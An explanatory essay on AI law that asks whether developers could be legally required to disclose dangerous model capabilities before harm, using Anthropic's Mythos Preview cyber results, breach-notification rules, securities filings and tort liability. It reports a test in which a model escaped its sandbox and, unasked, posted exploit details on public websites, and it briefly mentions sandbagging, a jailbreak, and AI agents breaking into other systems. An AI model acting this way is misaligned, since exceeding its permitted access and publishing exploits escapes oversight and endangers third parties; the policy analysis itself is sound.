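# How the Law Could Require Disclosure of Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Harm Occurs

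## What is a dangerous undisclosed capability, and who learns of it first?

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if a person used it or the model acted on it. One example is finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The capability is undisclosed until someone tells a public authority about it. The subject mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them.

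Such a company can discover a danger months before anyone outside does. Most legal duties to warn others begin after data have leaked or someone has been hurt. Pre-harm disclosure means reporting the danger before then. Whether a law could require it depends on what there is to report and who can report it.

### Capability, incident and harm

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance, a measured quantity such as its error on a test set, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance rises continuously, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A developer therefore cannot tell from its training plan when a model will become dangerous, and has to examine the model to find out.

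A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has used or noticed it. Capabilities that nobody has noticed pose a problem for lawmakers. An incident is an event in which someone uses the capability, the model acts on it, or a safeguard fails. Harm is the injury, property damage or data exposure that may follow.

A model can have a dangerous capability before any incident occurs, and an incident can occur without causing harm. The US company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, describes a test of an early version. A simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox, a computer with only a few permitted connections to the outside, and to get a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit, reached the open internet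 and emailed the researcher. Then, unasked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. The model had the capability to escape before the test began, and the escape and the postings were an incident. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anybody suffered, which makes the episode a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

A legal duty could begin at any of these moments, and lawyers call the fact or event that starts it the trigger. Harm is the easiest trigger to prove but the least useful to the people harmed. An incident has a date, but it may come long after the capability, or never. A capability gives the earliest warning, but what the developer knows about it depends on how the developer tests. The word "severe" also needs a threshold. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic's threshold includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident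 or $1 billion in damage.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that the model could, when a user directed it to, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

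The jump from the previous model was large. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview did it 181 times. According to Anthropic, the formal version of the test left out the browser's own sandbox, and almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so 181 is the number of successes, not of separate ways into Firefox. A broader test also showed a large improvement. Across roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused a single crash at the third of five levels of severity and nothing above it, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into usable pieces of an attack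 and then combine them into a complete one.

Those are the developer's own figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar but more cautious view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

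Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at repairing flaws. A company trying to build a model that programs better can therefore produce one that is also better at breaking into computer systems. A disclosure rule that covered only models built for a dangerous purpose would have missed this model.

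### Who knew, and when

The people watching the training were the first to suspect, from early signs, that the model had very strong general abilities. In response, Anthropic for the first time kept a model from wide internal use for 24 hours while a small group checked it for signs that it might damage internal systems. The company opened an early version to its staff on 24 February.

That was the start of internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Staff use the model for real work, often with broad permissions and less supervision than earlier models had received, and they learn things that no test has shown them. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour check did not catch the most concerning behaviour it eventually saw, which emerged only as employees used the model under monitoring. A disclosure duty tied to release would therefore not cover the period when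 the model is already acting on real systems and the developer is still finding out what it can do.

Anthropic then invited some outsiders to use the model. Evaluators, including the research organisations METR and Epoch AI and some government bodies, tested it before the announcement, and selected companies were already using it in March. The public found out by accident on 26 March, a month after staff began using the model, when a draft announcement turned up in an unsecured data store. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft included a warning that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

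Anthropic also decided which officials to tell. It briefed senior figures across the US government before any external release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Strictly speaking, the capability was therefore disclosed some time before the public announcement. But a briefing does not let officials test the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which defends US civilian infrastructure against cyberattack, had received a briefing but no access, while the National Security Agency was using the model. In Europe, the UK institute had tested it but Germany's cybersecurity agency had got only conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European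 Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. The EU's own cybersecurity agency was testing a successor, Mythos 5, only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The company chose the model's users in the same way. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the early-access programme, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. The choice mattered because access helped firms find flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) finds that firms with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. Anthropic may have chosen sensibly, but the choice was its own. A footnote in the System Card states that even the company's internal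 safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

After a model's general release, customers, researchers and attackers can all probe it, and some of them will notice things the developer did not. Mythos Preview never reached that stage, but its successor came out in June 2026 in what Anthropic (2026) calls two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That month the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to both, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to comply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company understood the cause of the suspension to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

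Even once harm occurs, the victims may not be the first to know. Nolan describes an earlier case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to get into roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated for ten days, and then notified those affected.

So at nearly every stage the developer knows most. Pilz and colleagues offer an economic explanation. As training becomes more efficient, more companies can afford any given level of performance, but the largest spenders also get more for their money, so they keep reaching new capabilities first. The others catch up later, though how much later is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Yet GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI, soon finished the UK institute's 32-step attack in 3 of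 10 attempts, the score Mythos Preview had first achieved. A report that arrives half a year late may describe something several companies can already do.

### How a capability stays undisclosed

Sometimes the developer knows about a dangerous capability and keeps silent, not necessarily for bad reasons. When Anthropic published its findings, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have shown attackers what to exploit. Commercial habit also plays a part. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that developers tended to share information about capabilities late, often only at deployment and sometimes afterwards. OpenAI made GPT-4o available in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until August. None of the voluntary international codes they reviewed required developers to share this information any earlier. Whatever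 the motive, silence is the simplest case for a lawmaker because the developer already has the information on file.

A dangerous capability may also go undisclosed because the developer never tested for it. A duty to report what one knows would then produce no report. Worse, it gives a company a reason not to test. The Mythos Preview case shows how easily this gap could arise without any plan to avoid the truth. The model solved every challenge in the portion of Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, that Anthropic ran. A developer that stopped there would have learned only that its model did well on exercises. Anthropic's researchers learned what the model could do to operating systems and browsers because they went on to test it on real software.

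The remaining possibility is that the developer tested for the capability and missed it. Getting a model to show the most it can do in testing, which is called elicitation, takes work. For its chemical and biological tests, Anthropic gave the model tools, rewrote its instructions after studying failures, and where necessary used a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. Without such steps the model scores lower, but it is no less dangerous in the hands of anyone who takes them. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the institute's tests understate what models can do, because they limit how much text a model may process per task and use simple supporting software. It also describes a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, that finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation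 that the earlier version had failed to solve.

Better supporting software can mislead in the other direction. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-hunting system around a very small model and planted nine weaknesses for it to find. The full system found all nine, but without the hand-built components, the model triggered none of them and pointed to the right line of code for two. They conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the software around it and the test taken together. That seems right, and it makes a statute harder to draft, because any claim about what a model can do is then a claim about what it can do with a particular amount of help.

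A model may also do worse in a test than it would elsewhere, so that a low score looks like a real limit. Evaluators call this sandbagging when the model holds back deliberately. Anthropic monitored for sandbagging and found none, but it also admits that oversights it discovered late in its evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating what its models can do.

When a company files no report, an authority cannot tell whether it has nothing to report, has not tested for dangerous capabilities, has tested badly, or is deliberately withholding what it found. A duty to report addresses only deliberate withholding. Addressing inadequate or absent testing would require a duty to test and a standard for how much effort the developer must put into it.

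### A model that can break into hospital software

Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model. Its testers give the model a copy of a program that many hospitals use, on a machine cut off from the internet, and the model finds a way to break into it. Nobody has been hurt, no data have leaked, and the model has not left the company.

The example is invented but plausible. Anthropic lists storing medical records among the tasks that depend on flawed software, and notes that attacks on individual hospitals can put lives at risk. In the terms used above, the developer has found a capability, but there has been no incident, because the test went as planned, and no harm. A few employees know what the test found, but the program's maker, the hospitals, their patients and the government do not.

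The employees know that this program has a particular flaw and that the model can break into software of this kind. The security industry customarily handles such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only later. Anthropic's version allows up to 135 days from the report. The maker can patch the flaw, but the model keeps its ability, and the program's next version or a competitor's program may be just as vulnerable to it. The model's developer could tell the maker everything about the flaw without any public authority learning about the model.

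The case would be harder if the testers had never tried hospital software, or had given the model ten minutes when it needed a night, because the hospitals would be just as exposed and nobody would know.

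## Why do breach notification laws apply only after a breach?

Breach notification laws require an organisation to tell people when it has let their personal information leak. California passed the first such US law in 2002. All 50 states now have one, according to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, though there is no comprehensive federal equivalent. In the act's findings, reproduced by the law firm Steptoe, the California legislature reasoned that victims of identity theft have to act quickly to limit the damage, so they need to hear quickly that someone may misuse their information.

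The required contents of a notice follow from that purpose. Under California's law, as FindLaw prints it, the business must list the kinds of information involved. If Social Security numbers leaked, it must also include contact details for the credit agencies, and if the business was the source of the breach, it must generally offer a year of free identity-theft protection. These details are meant for the particular people affected, and the business cannot write to them until it knows whose information leaked.

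A breach notice is an early warning of identity theft, because the leak usually comes before the fraud. California's legislators required notice at about the earliest point at which a company can say who is in danger, which for a stolen database is the theft itself. But a company whose AI model can break into hospital software may not be able to say who is in danger until someone attacks a hospital.

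### What starts each duty

California requires a business that owns or licenses computerised personal information to notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired that information, or if the business reasonably believes so. The rule covers encrypted information only if the intruder also got the key. The law defines "personal information" by a closed list, which includes a name combined with a Social Security number or with medical information. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days to notify residents after it discovers the breach or is told of it, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025) explains.

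Under the "reasonably believe" standard, a business cannot withhold notice merely because it is unsure whether the intruder copied the files. The duty to notify can apply despite considerable doubt about a past event, but it does not cover events that have not happened.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a breach more broadly, to include the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised disclosure or access, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. A company that accidentally wipes its patient files may therefore have to report the loss even if no outsider saw them. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the organisation to tell the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put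 people's rights and freedoms at risk.

Applying that exception requires somebody to predict what might follow from a breach, but only after the breach has occurred. Fewer breaches may soon have to be reported. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only where a high risk is likely, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

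India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose duties take effect in stages, requires a company to tell the Data Protection Board and each affected person about a personal data breach. The Act defines this as unauthorised processing, or accidental disclosure or loss, that compromises the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Separately, India's cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, requires organisations to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. This deadline also covers AI-related incidents, as Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) note in *Cybersecurity 2026*. CERT-In's list is unusually wide and includes targeted scanning of critical networks, so an attack can be reportable even if it fails, but only once someone has attempted it.

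In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, adopted a rule on cyber incidents. A public company must disclose any cybersecurity incident that it experiences and determines to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. It must do so within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not of the incident itself. To stop companies from putting off that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay", according to Cooley's *SEC adopts comprehensive cybersecurity disclosure requirements*. Because the incident rule covers only incidents that a company "experiences", it would not apply to a model's new hacking ability, even if the company decided that this ability was the most important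 fact about its business.

The table shows why none of these rules would require a report in the hospital case from the previous section, in which an unreleased model finds a way into hospital software during a test.

| Rule | What starts the duty | What is missing in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | Discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information | An acquisition: the test machine held a program and no patient records |
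| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach that may put people at risk | A personal data breach |
| India's data protection Act | A personal data breach | A personal data breach |
| India's six-hour rule | Noticing a listed cyber incident | An incident: the developer ran its own test on its own machine |
| SEC incident rule | Deciding that an incident the company experienced is material | An incident on the company's own systems |

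The deadlines range from six hours to 30 days, but the difference doesn't matter here because however short legislators make a deadline, the report still comes after the event.

Suppose instead that the model had escaped from the test machine and copied a real hospital's patient records. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions a report of a similar case, in which an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Breach laws would now apply, but mainly to the hospital, which is responsible for the records. Its patients would learn what kinds of information had leaked and, in general terms, how. California doesn't require the notice to say what else the intruder can do, and the hospital might not know that the intruder was an AI model. Breach law also doesn't require anyone to warn the other hospitals that run the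 same program. So a breach notice can leave an AI model's capability undisclosed even when the model caused the breach.

### Flaws that attackers are already using

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer because it covers flaws in products whether or not personal data have leaked. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and a national incident response team. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is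 due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

The words "actively exploited" exclude the hospital case. The manufacturer needs reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A zero-day vulnerability with no sign of malicious use does not trigger the duty on its own, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* makes clear. Imagine that the AI developer tells the program's maker about the flaw through coordinated disclosure. The maker then knows that its product has a hole through which an attacker could enter hospitals across Europe. It still has no duty to report the hole, because no attacker has used it. (If the program counts as a medical device, the Act leaves it to other EU law altogether.)

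The AI developer has even less to report, because the duty covers flaws in a manufacturer's own product and this flaw is in somebody else's. Treating the AI model as the product would not bring an unreleased model under the duty, since it is not on the market. Even after release, an ability to attack other companies' software is hard to describe as a vulnerability in the model, because the model is working well.

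The Act also requires manufacturers to report only the events they know about. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company becomes aware once an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. It does not have to search its older products for such events, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A similar rule for AI would miss every capability that a developer had not tested for.

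The definition of a severe incident is a more promising model. An incident can qualify if it is only "capable of" harming a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or of letting malicious code into users' systems. Mondaq gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel through which a manufacturer sends security updates. The manufacturer must report this even if users have not yet received anything harmful. EU legislators have therefore accepted possible damage as enough to require a report within 24 hours, provided that some incident has occurred. A near miss like Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox during an Anthropic test resembles such an incident much more closely than a successful test does.

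The Act also provides for voluntary reports of vulnerabilities, threats and near misses, but a company that wants to keep a problem quiet can choose not to file one. The reporting platform went live on 11 September without a way to submit voluntary reports, and ENISA plans to add one in a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

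### Warnings to investors

Securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to tell investors about the material risks to its business, including events that have never happened. For an AI developer, those risks can include capabilities its models may turn out to have.

Anthropic's share offering warned investors about some risks that bear directly on undisclosed capabilities. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed publicly in October. Risk factors take up 93 of the public filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Wang and Soni, who reviewed the prospectus before the public filing, report a warning that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, which the company may not discover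 until after deployment and after significant safety incidents. Anthropic also told investors that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

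These are striking statements for a company to make in a document meant to sell its shares, but they are almost useless as warnings to anyone who might have to defend a hospital, because the passages reporters quoted describe kinds of danger rather than test results for a particular model. For example, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic presents self-preserving behaviour as a concern about advanced future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves that way now.

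The length of the list does not help much either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A reader cannot easily tell which risks are remote and which ones have recently worried the staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts of the filing closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of keeping models under control mostly as an ordinary business matter. That is roughly what one should expect of a securities filing, because investors need to know what could reduce the value of their shares, and a danger that would fall entirely on other people might not reduce it.

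The timing of disclosure also depends on the company's finances. Anthropic submitted its draft almost two months after it announced Mythos Preview, because it was then preparing to sell shares. A developer that raises money privately need not publish a prospectus, however dangerous its models. Once a company is public, it has to keep investors informed, but what it must disclose still depends on what matters to them.

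Securities law shows that a legislature can require a company to describe a danger in writing before anything goes wrong. But its disclosures go to the wrong recipients for this purpose and contain the wrong level of detail. A public prospectus would also be a poor place to explain how a model can break into hospital computer systems. Even in incident reports, the SEC lets companies leave out technical information that could hinder a repair.

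### Why a narrow trigger suits a breach

There are good reasons to require notification only after a breach. A company can investigate a leak, and a court can later check the facts. A leak has a date, or at least a range of dates, and the affected files usually show whose information they held. People who are told about a leak can also do something in response. Suppose companies instead had to write to their customers about every weakness they found in their own systems. Customers could not fix these weaknesses themselves, and they would soon stop reading the letters because most would concern leaks that never happened.

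Early critics of California's law objected even to notices sent after a breach. They feared that other attackers would learn of a weakness from a notice before the company could fix it, and that notices would invite class actions where nobody had been harmed, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure Of Security Breaches Required By New California Privacy Legislation*. Both worries are stronger when no breach has occurred. Regulators have also tried to keep minor reports from crowding out important ones. In 2024 an SEC official discouraged companies from voluntarily reporting immaterial cyber incidents under the item meant for material ones, as Debevoise (2025) recounts. The EU's proposed high-risk threshold would have a similar effect.

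The argument from clear facts partly applies to a dangerous capability. A test result has a date and a record, and whether the model got into the program is a matter of fact. The implications of the result are harder to determine because they depend on the tools and effort that went into the test. A regulator would have more to argue about than it does with a stolen database, but it would still have documented evidence to start from.

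A false alarm does less harm when it goes to a specialist authority, where it takes up some officials' time, than when it goes to a million patients and frightens them. The GDPR reflects this difference by requiring an organisation to tell the authority about a breach unless a risk is unlikely, but to tell the people affected only when the risk is high. The argument for a narrow trigger is therefore mostly about writing to the public too often, and it is much weaker when applied to confidential reports to an authority.

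The argument from identifiable victims does not apply to dangerous AI capabilities. A company that loses a database can use its own records to work out whom to warn, but a developer whose model can break into hospital software has no such records. The victims could be patients at any hospital that uses that software, or other software with a similar flaw, depending on who gets hold of the model and what they decide to attack. If the law required a report only once the developer could identify the victims, the report would come after the attack.

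CNA's explainer describes the resulting gap in US law. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific trigger. Newer AI laws add their own incident reporting requirements, but the general rules on breaches and cyber incidents do not require the developer in the hospital case to tell any public authority.

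## Can liability law make developers disclose a danger before anyone is injured?

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever is responsible and claim compensation. Unlike breach notification law, it doesn't list events that must be reported or set deadlines for reporting them. It influences a company mainly through the prospect of having to pay, which can make a developer more careful with a dangerous model long before an accident. But a careful developer may still not tell the authorities about the danger, and fear of a lawsuit can give it a reason to keep quiet, or not to test at all.

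### What a negligence claim needs

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the most general ground for such a lawsuit. The person suing normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a US company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. So the developer whose unreleased model can break into hospital software owes that duty to the patients in danger, even though it doesn't know who they are.

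A court would decide whether the developer breached that duty by asking whether its precautions were reasonable. Courts treat violating a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. If the law, or even just industry custom, required developers to report dangerous capabilities, a developer that kept silent would therefore be easier to sue after an accident.

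Causation is harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if the victim finds out, a judge may decide that the developer is not responsible because the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the industry's own public warnings about misuse will make that defence less persuasive.

The hospital case fails on the last element because no patient has been injured. Even if the developer had run its test carelessly, no patient could claim damages. The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule to federal courts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over those errors. The Court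 held that a risk of future harm does not by itself justify damages, but that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit work in advance?

Defenders of liability reply that the threat of liability can work without a lawsuit, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can judge new kinds of carelessness without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

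Events in Florida lend some support to the idea that litigation can matter before a court awards damages. In September 2026 the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face.

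The threat is weakest for the largest disasters, because no defendant can pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $50 million. But if the disaster happens, the company pays out its $5 billion and goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. Its expected liability is only 0.1% of $5 billion, or $5 million. In general:

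expected liability = probability of harm × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Now suppose the developer could remove the danger by delaying the model's release, at a cost of $20 million. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so owners who cared only about profit would release the model on schedule. They would do the same if the possible harm were $500 billion, because the company would still lose only $5 billion. These figures assume that the victims always win. If they won half the time, the expected liability would fall to $2.5 million.

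Google and Meta have far more than $5 billion, so for them the gap appears only at larger losses. Managers also have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their reputations and consciences. The calculation covers only the incentive added by the fear of damages.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, since the insurer would have to pay and would charge more for a dangerous model. But Anthropic warned investors in a 10 November filing that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

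### Why a developer might prefer not to test

Negligence depends on what a company knew or should have known. In US litigation, the victims' lawyers can demand internal documents. A report written before release, recording that the model could break into hospital software, would be some of the strongest evidence they could find, because it would show that the company foresaw the danger. It might also support punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. If the company sends the report to a public authority, a copy exists that the company does not control.

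A developer that did not know about a danger because it never tested for it can still be held liable if a court finds that a reasonable developer would have run the test. But proving what a reasonable developer would have done is usually harder than proving what a test report said.

A second invented example shows how this could affect a decision. A model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which its developer could afford to pay. A test would reveal the danger, and a $5 million fix would remove it. Suppose the victims would win 30% of the time if the developer had never tested, and 90% of the time if it had tested and released the model anyway. Under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, assume they would always win. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, the developer faces these expected costs:

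| What the developer does | Cost under negligence | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without testing | $3 million | $10 million |
| Tests, then releases unchanged | $9 million | $10 million |
| Tests, then fixes the model | $5 million | $5 million |

Under negligence law, the cheapest choice for the developer in this example is not to test, even though a $5 million fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that already had the test result would pay for the fix. This outcome depends on the percentages invented for the example. If victims won 60% of the time against a developer that had not tested, skipping the test would cost it $6 million in expected damages, and testing would become the better choice. Courts could therefore remove much of the incentive to avoid testing by holding companies liable more often when they skip obvious tests, but only if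 someone shows the courts which tests were obvious.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and calls relying on tort liability alone "in certain respects perverse". The warning is more persuasive because the same article defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability.

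US evidence law generally bars victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. A safe harbour, a legal promise to spare a company some penalty if it reports a danger promptly, would apply the same reasoning to reports.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous models

The table shows why strict liability appeals to people who worry about testing. If a company has to pay regardless of what it knew, a test report no longer decides whether it is liable, and finding the danger early gives it a chance to avoid the cost. The report could still help victims prove causation or win punitive damages, so the company would still have some incentive to avoid written evidence.

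US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. They might extend this rule to frontier AI development, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous. Courts also usually don't apply the rule to manufacturers of dangerous objects once those objects have left their control.

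A legislature could settle the matter by statute, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for US states. Its summary, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), proposes strict liability when a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over any 12-month period:

- at least 100 deaths
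- at least 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion or more in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. The bill would void contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that allow others to run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

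Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives too little weight to a model's benefits for people other than its developer. A new model might help thousands of companies repair their software, but the developer would collect only part of that value in fees. If it also had to pay for every harm, it might hold back a model that would do more good than damage. A court applying negligence can weigh those wider benefits when it decides what care was reasonable. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe on the scale the bill describes, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know whether there will be one.

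The bill doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem either. It would make the developer with $5 billion in assets liable for the full $50 billion, but the victims would still collect no more than $5 billion. The harms large enough to trigger the bill are also the most likely to exceed what a developer can pay.

### Punishing the risk of a larger disaster

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, but the carelessness that could cause them may also cause smaller accidents. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in those smaller cases to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer ran.

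The company with $5 billion in assets faces $50 million of expected harm from a catastrophe but only $5 million of expected liability, which leaves $45 million that it has no financial reason to consider. Suppose the same model also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident that costs $10 million. To make up the difference, a court would have to award $4.5 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, because 1% of $4.5 billion is $45 million. The company could pay that award, but doing so would use up nearly all of its assets.

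That would be 450 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it caused, so Weil's approach has some chance, but an award this large would face a serious challenge. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened. Experts disagree widely about such chances, and a tenfold difference in the estimate would change the award roughly tenfold.

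Weil's proposal could also discourage disclosure. It would make near misses and small failures more expensive, which should encourage care, but an authority would particularly want developers to report those events. If a minor accident could cost $4.5 billion, a developer would have a very strong reason to hide it or settle privately before a judge heard about it.

### Better evidence through product liability or negligence

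The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, deals more directly with missing tests. It would treat a frontier model as a product, ending a dispute over whether product liability law covers software. When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer had tested it for dangerous capabilities, whether the testers were independent enough, and whether the developer had repeated the tests after making the model more capable.

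The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after the model's deployment or release. If it couldn't produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have counted against the developer. This would remove much of the advantage of having no evidence, but not all of it, because a court may not draw the inference, and a gap in the records is less damning than a memo describing the danger.

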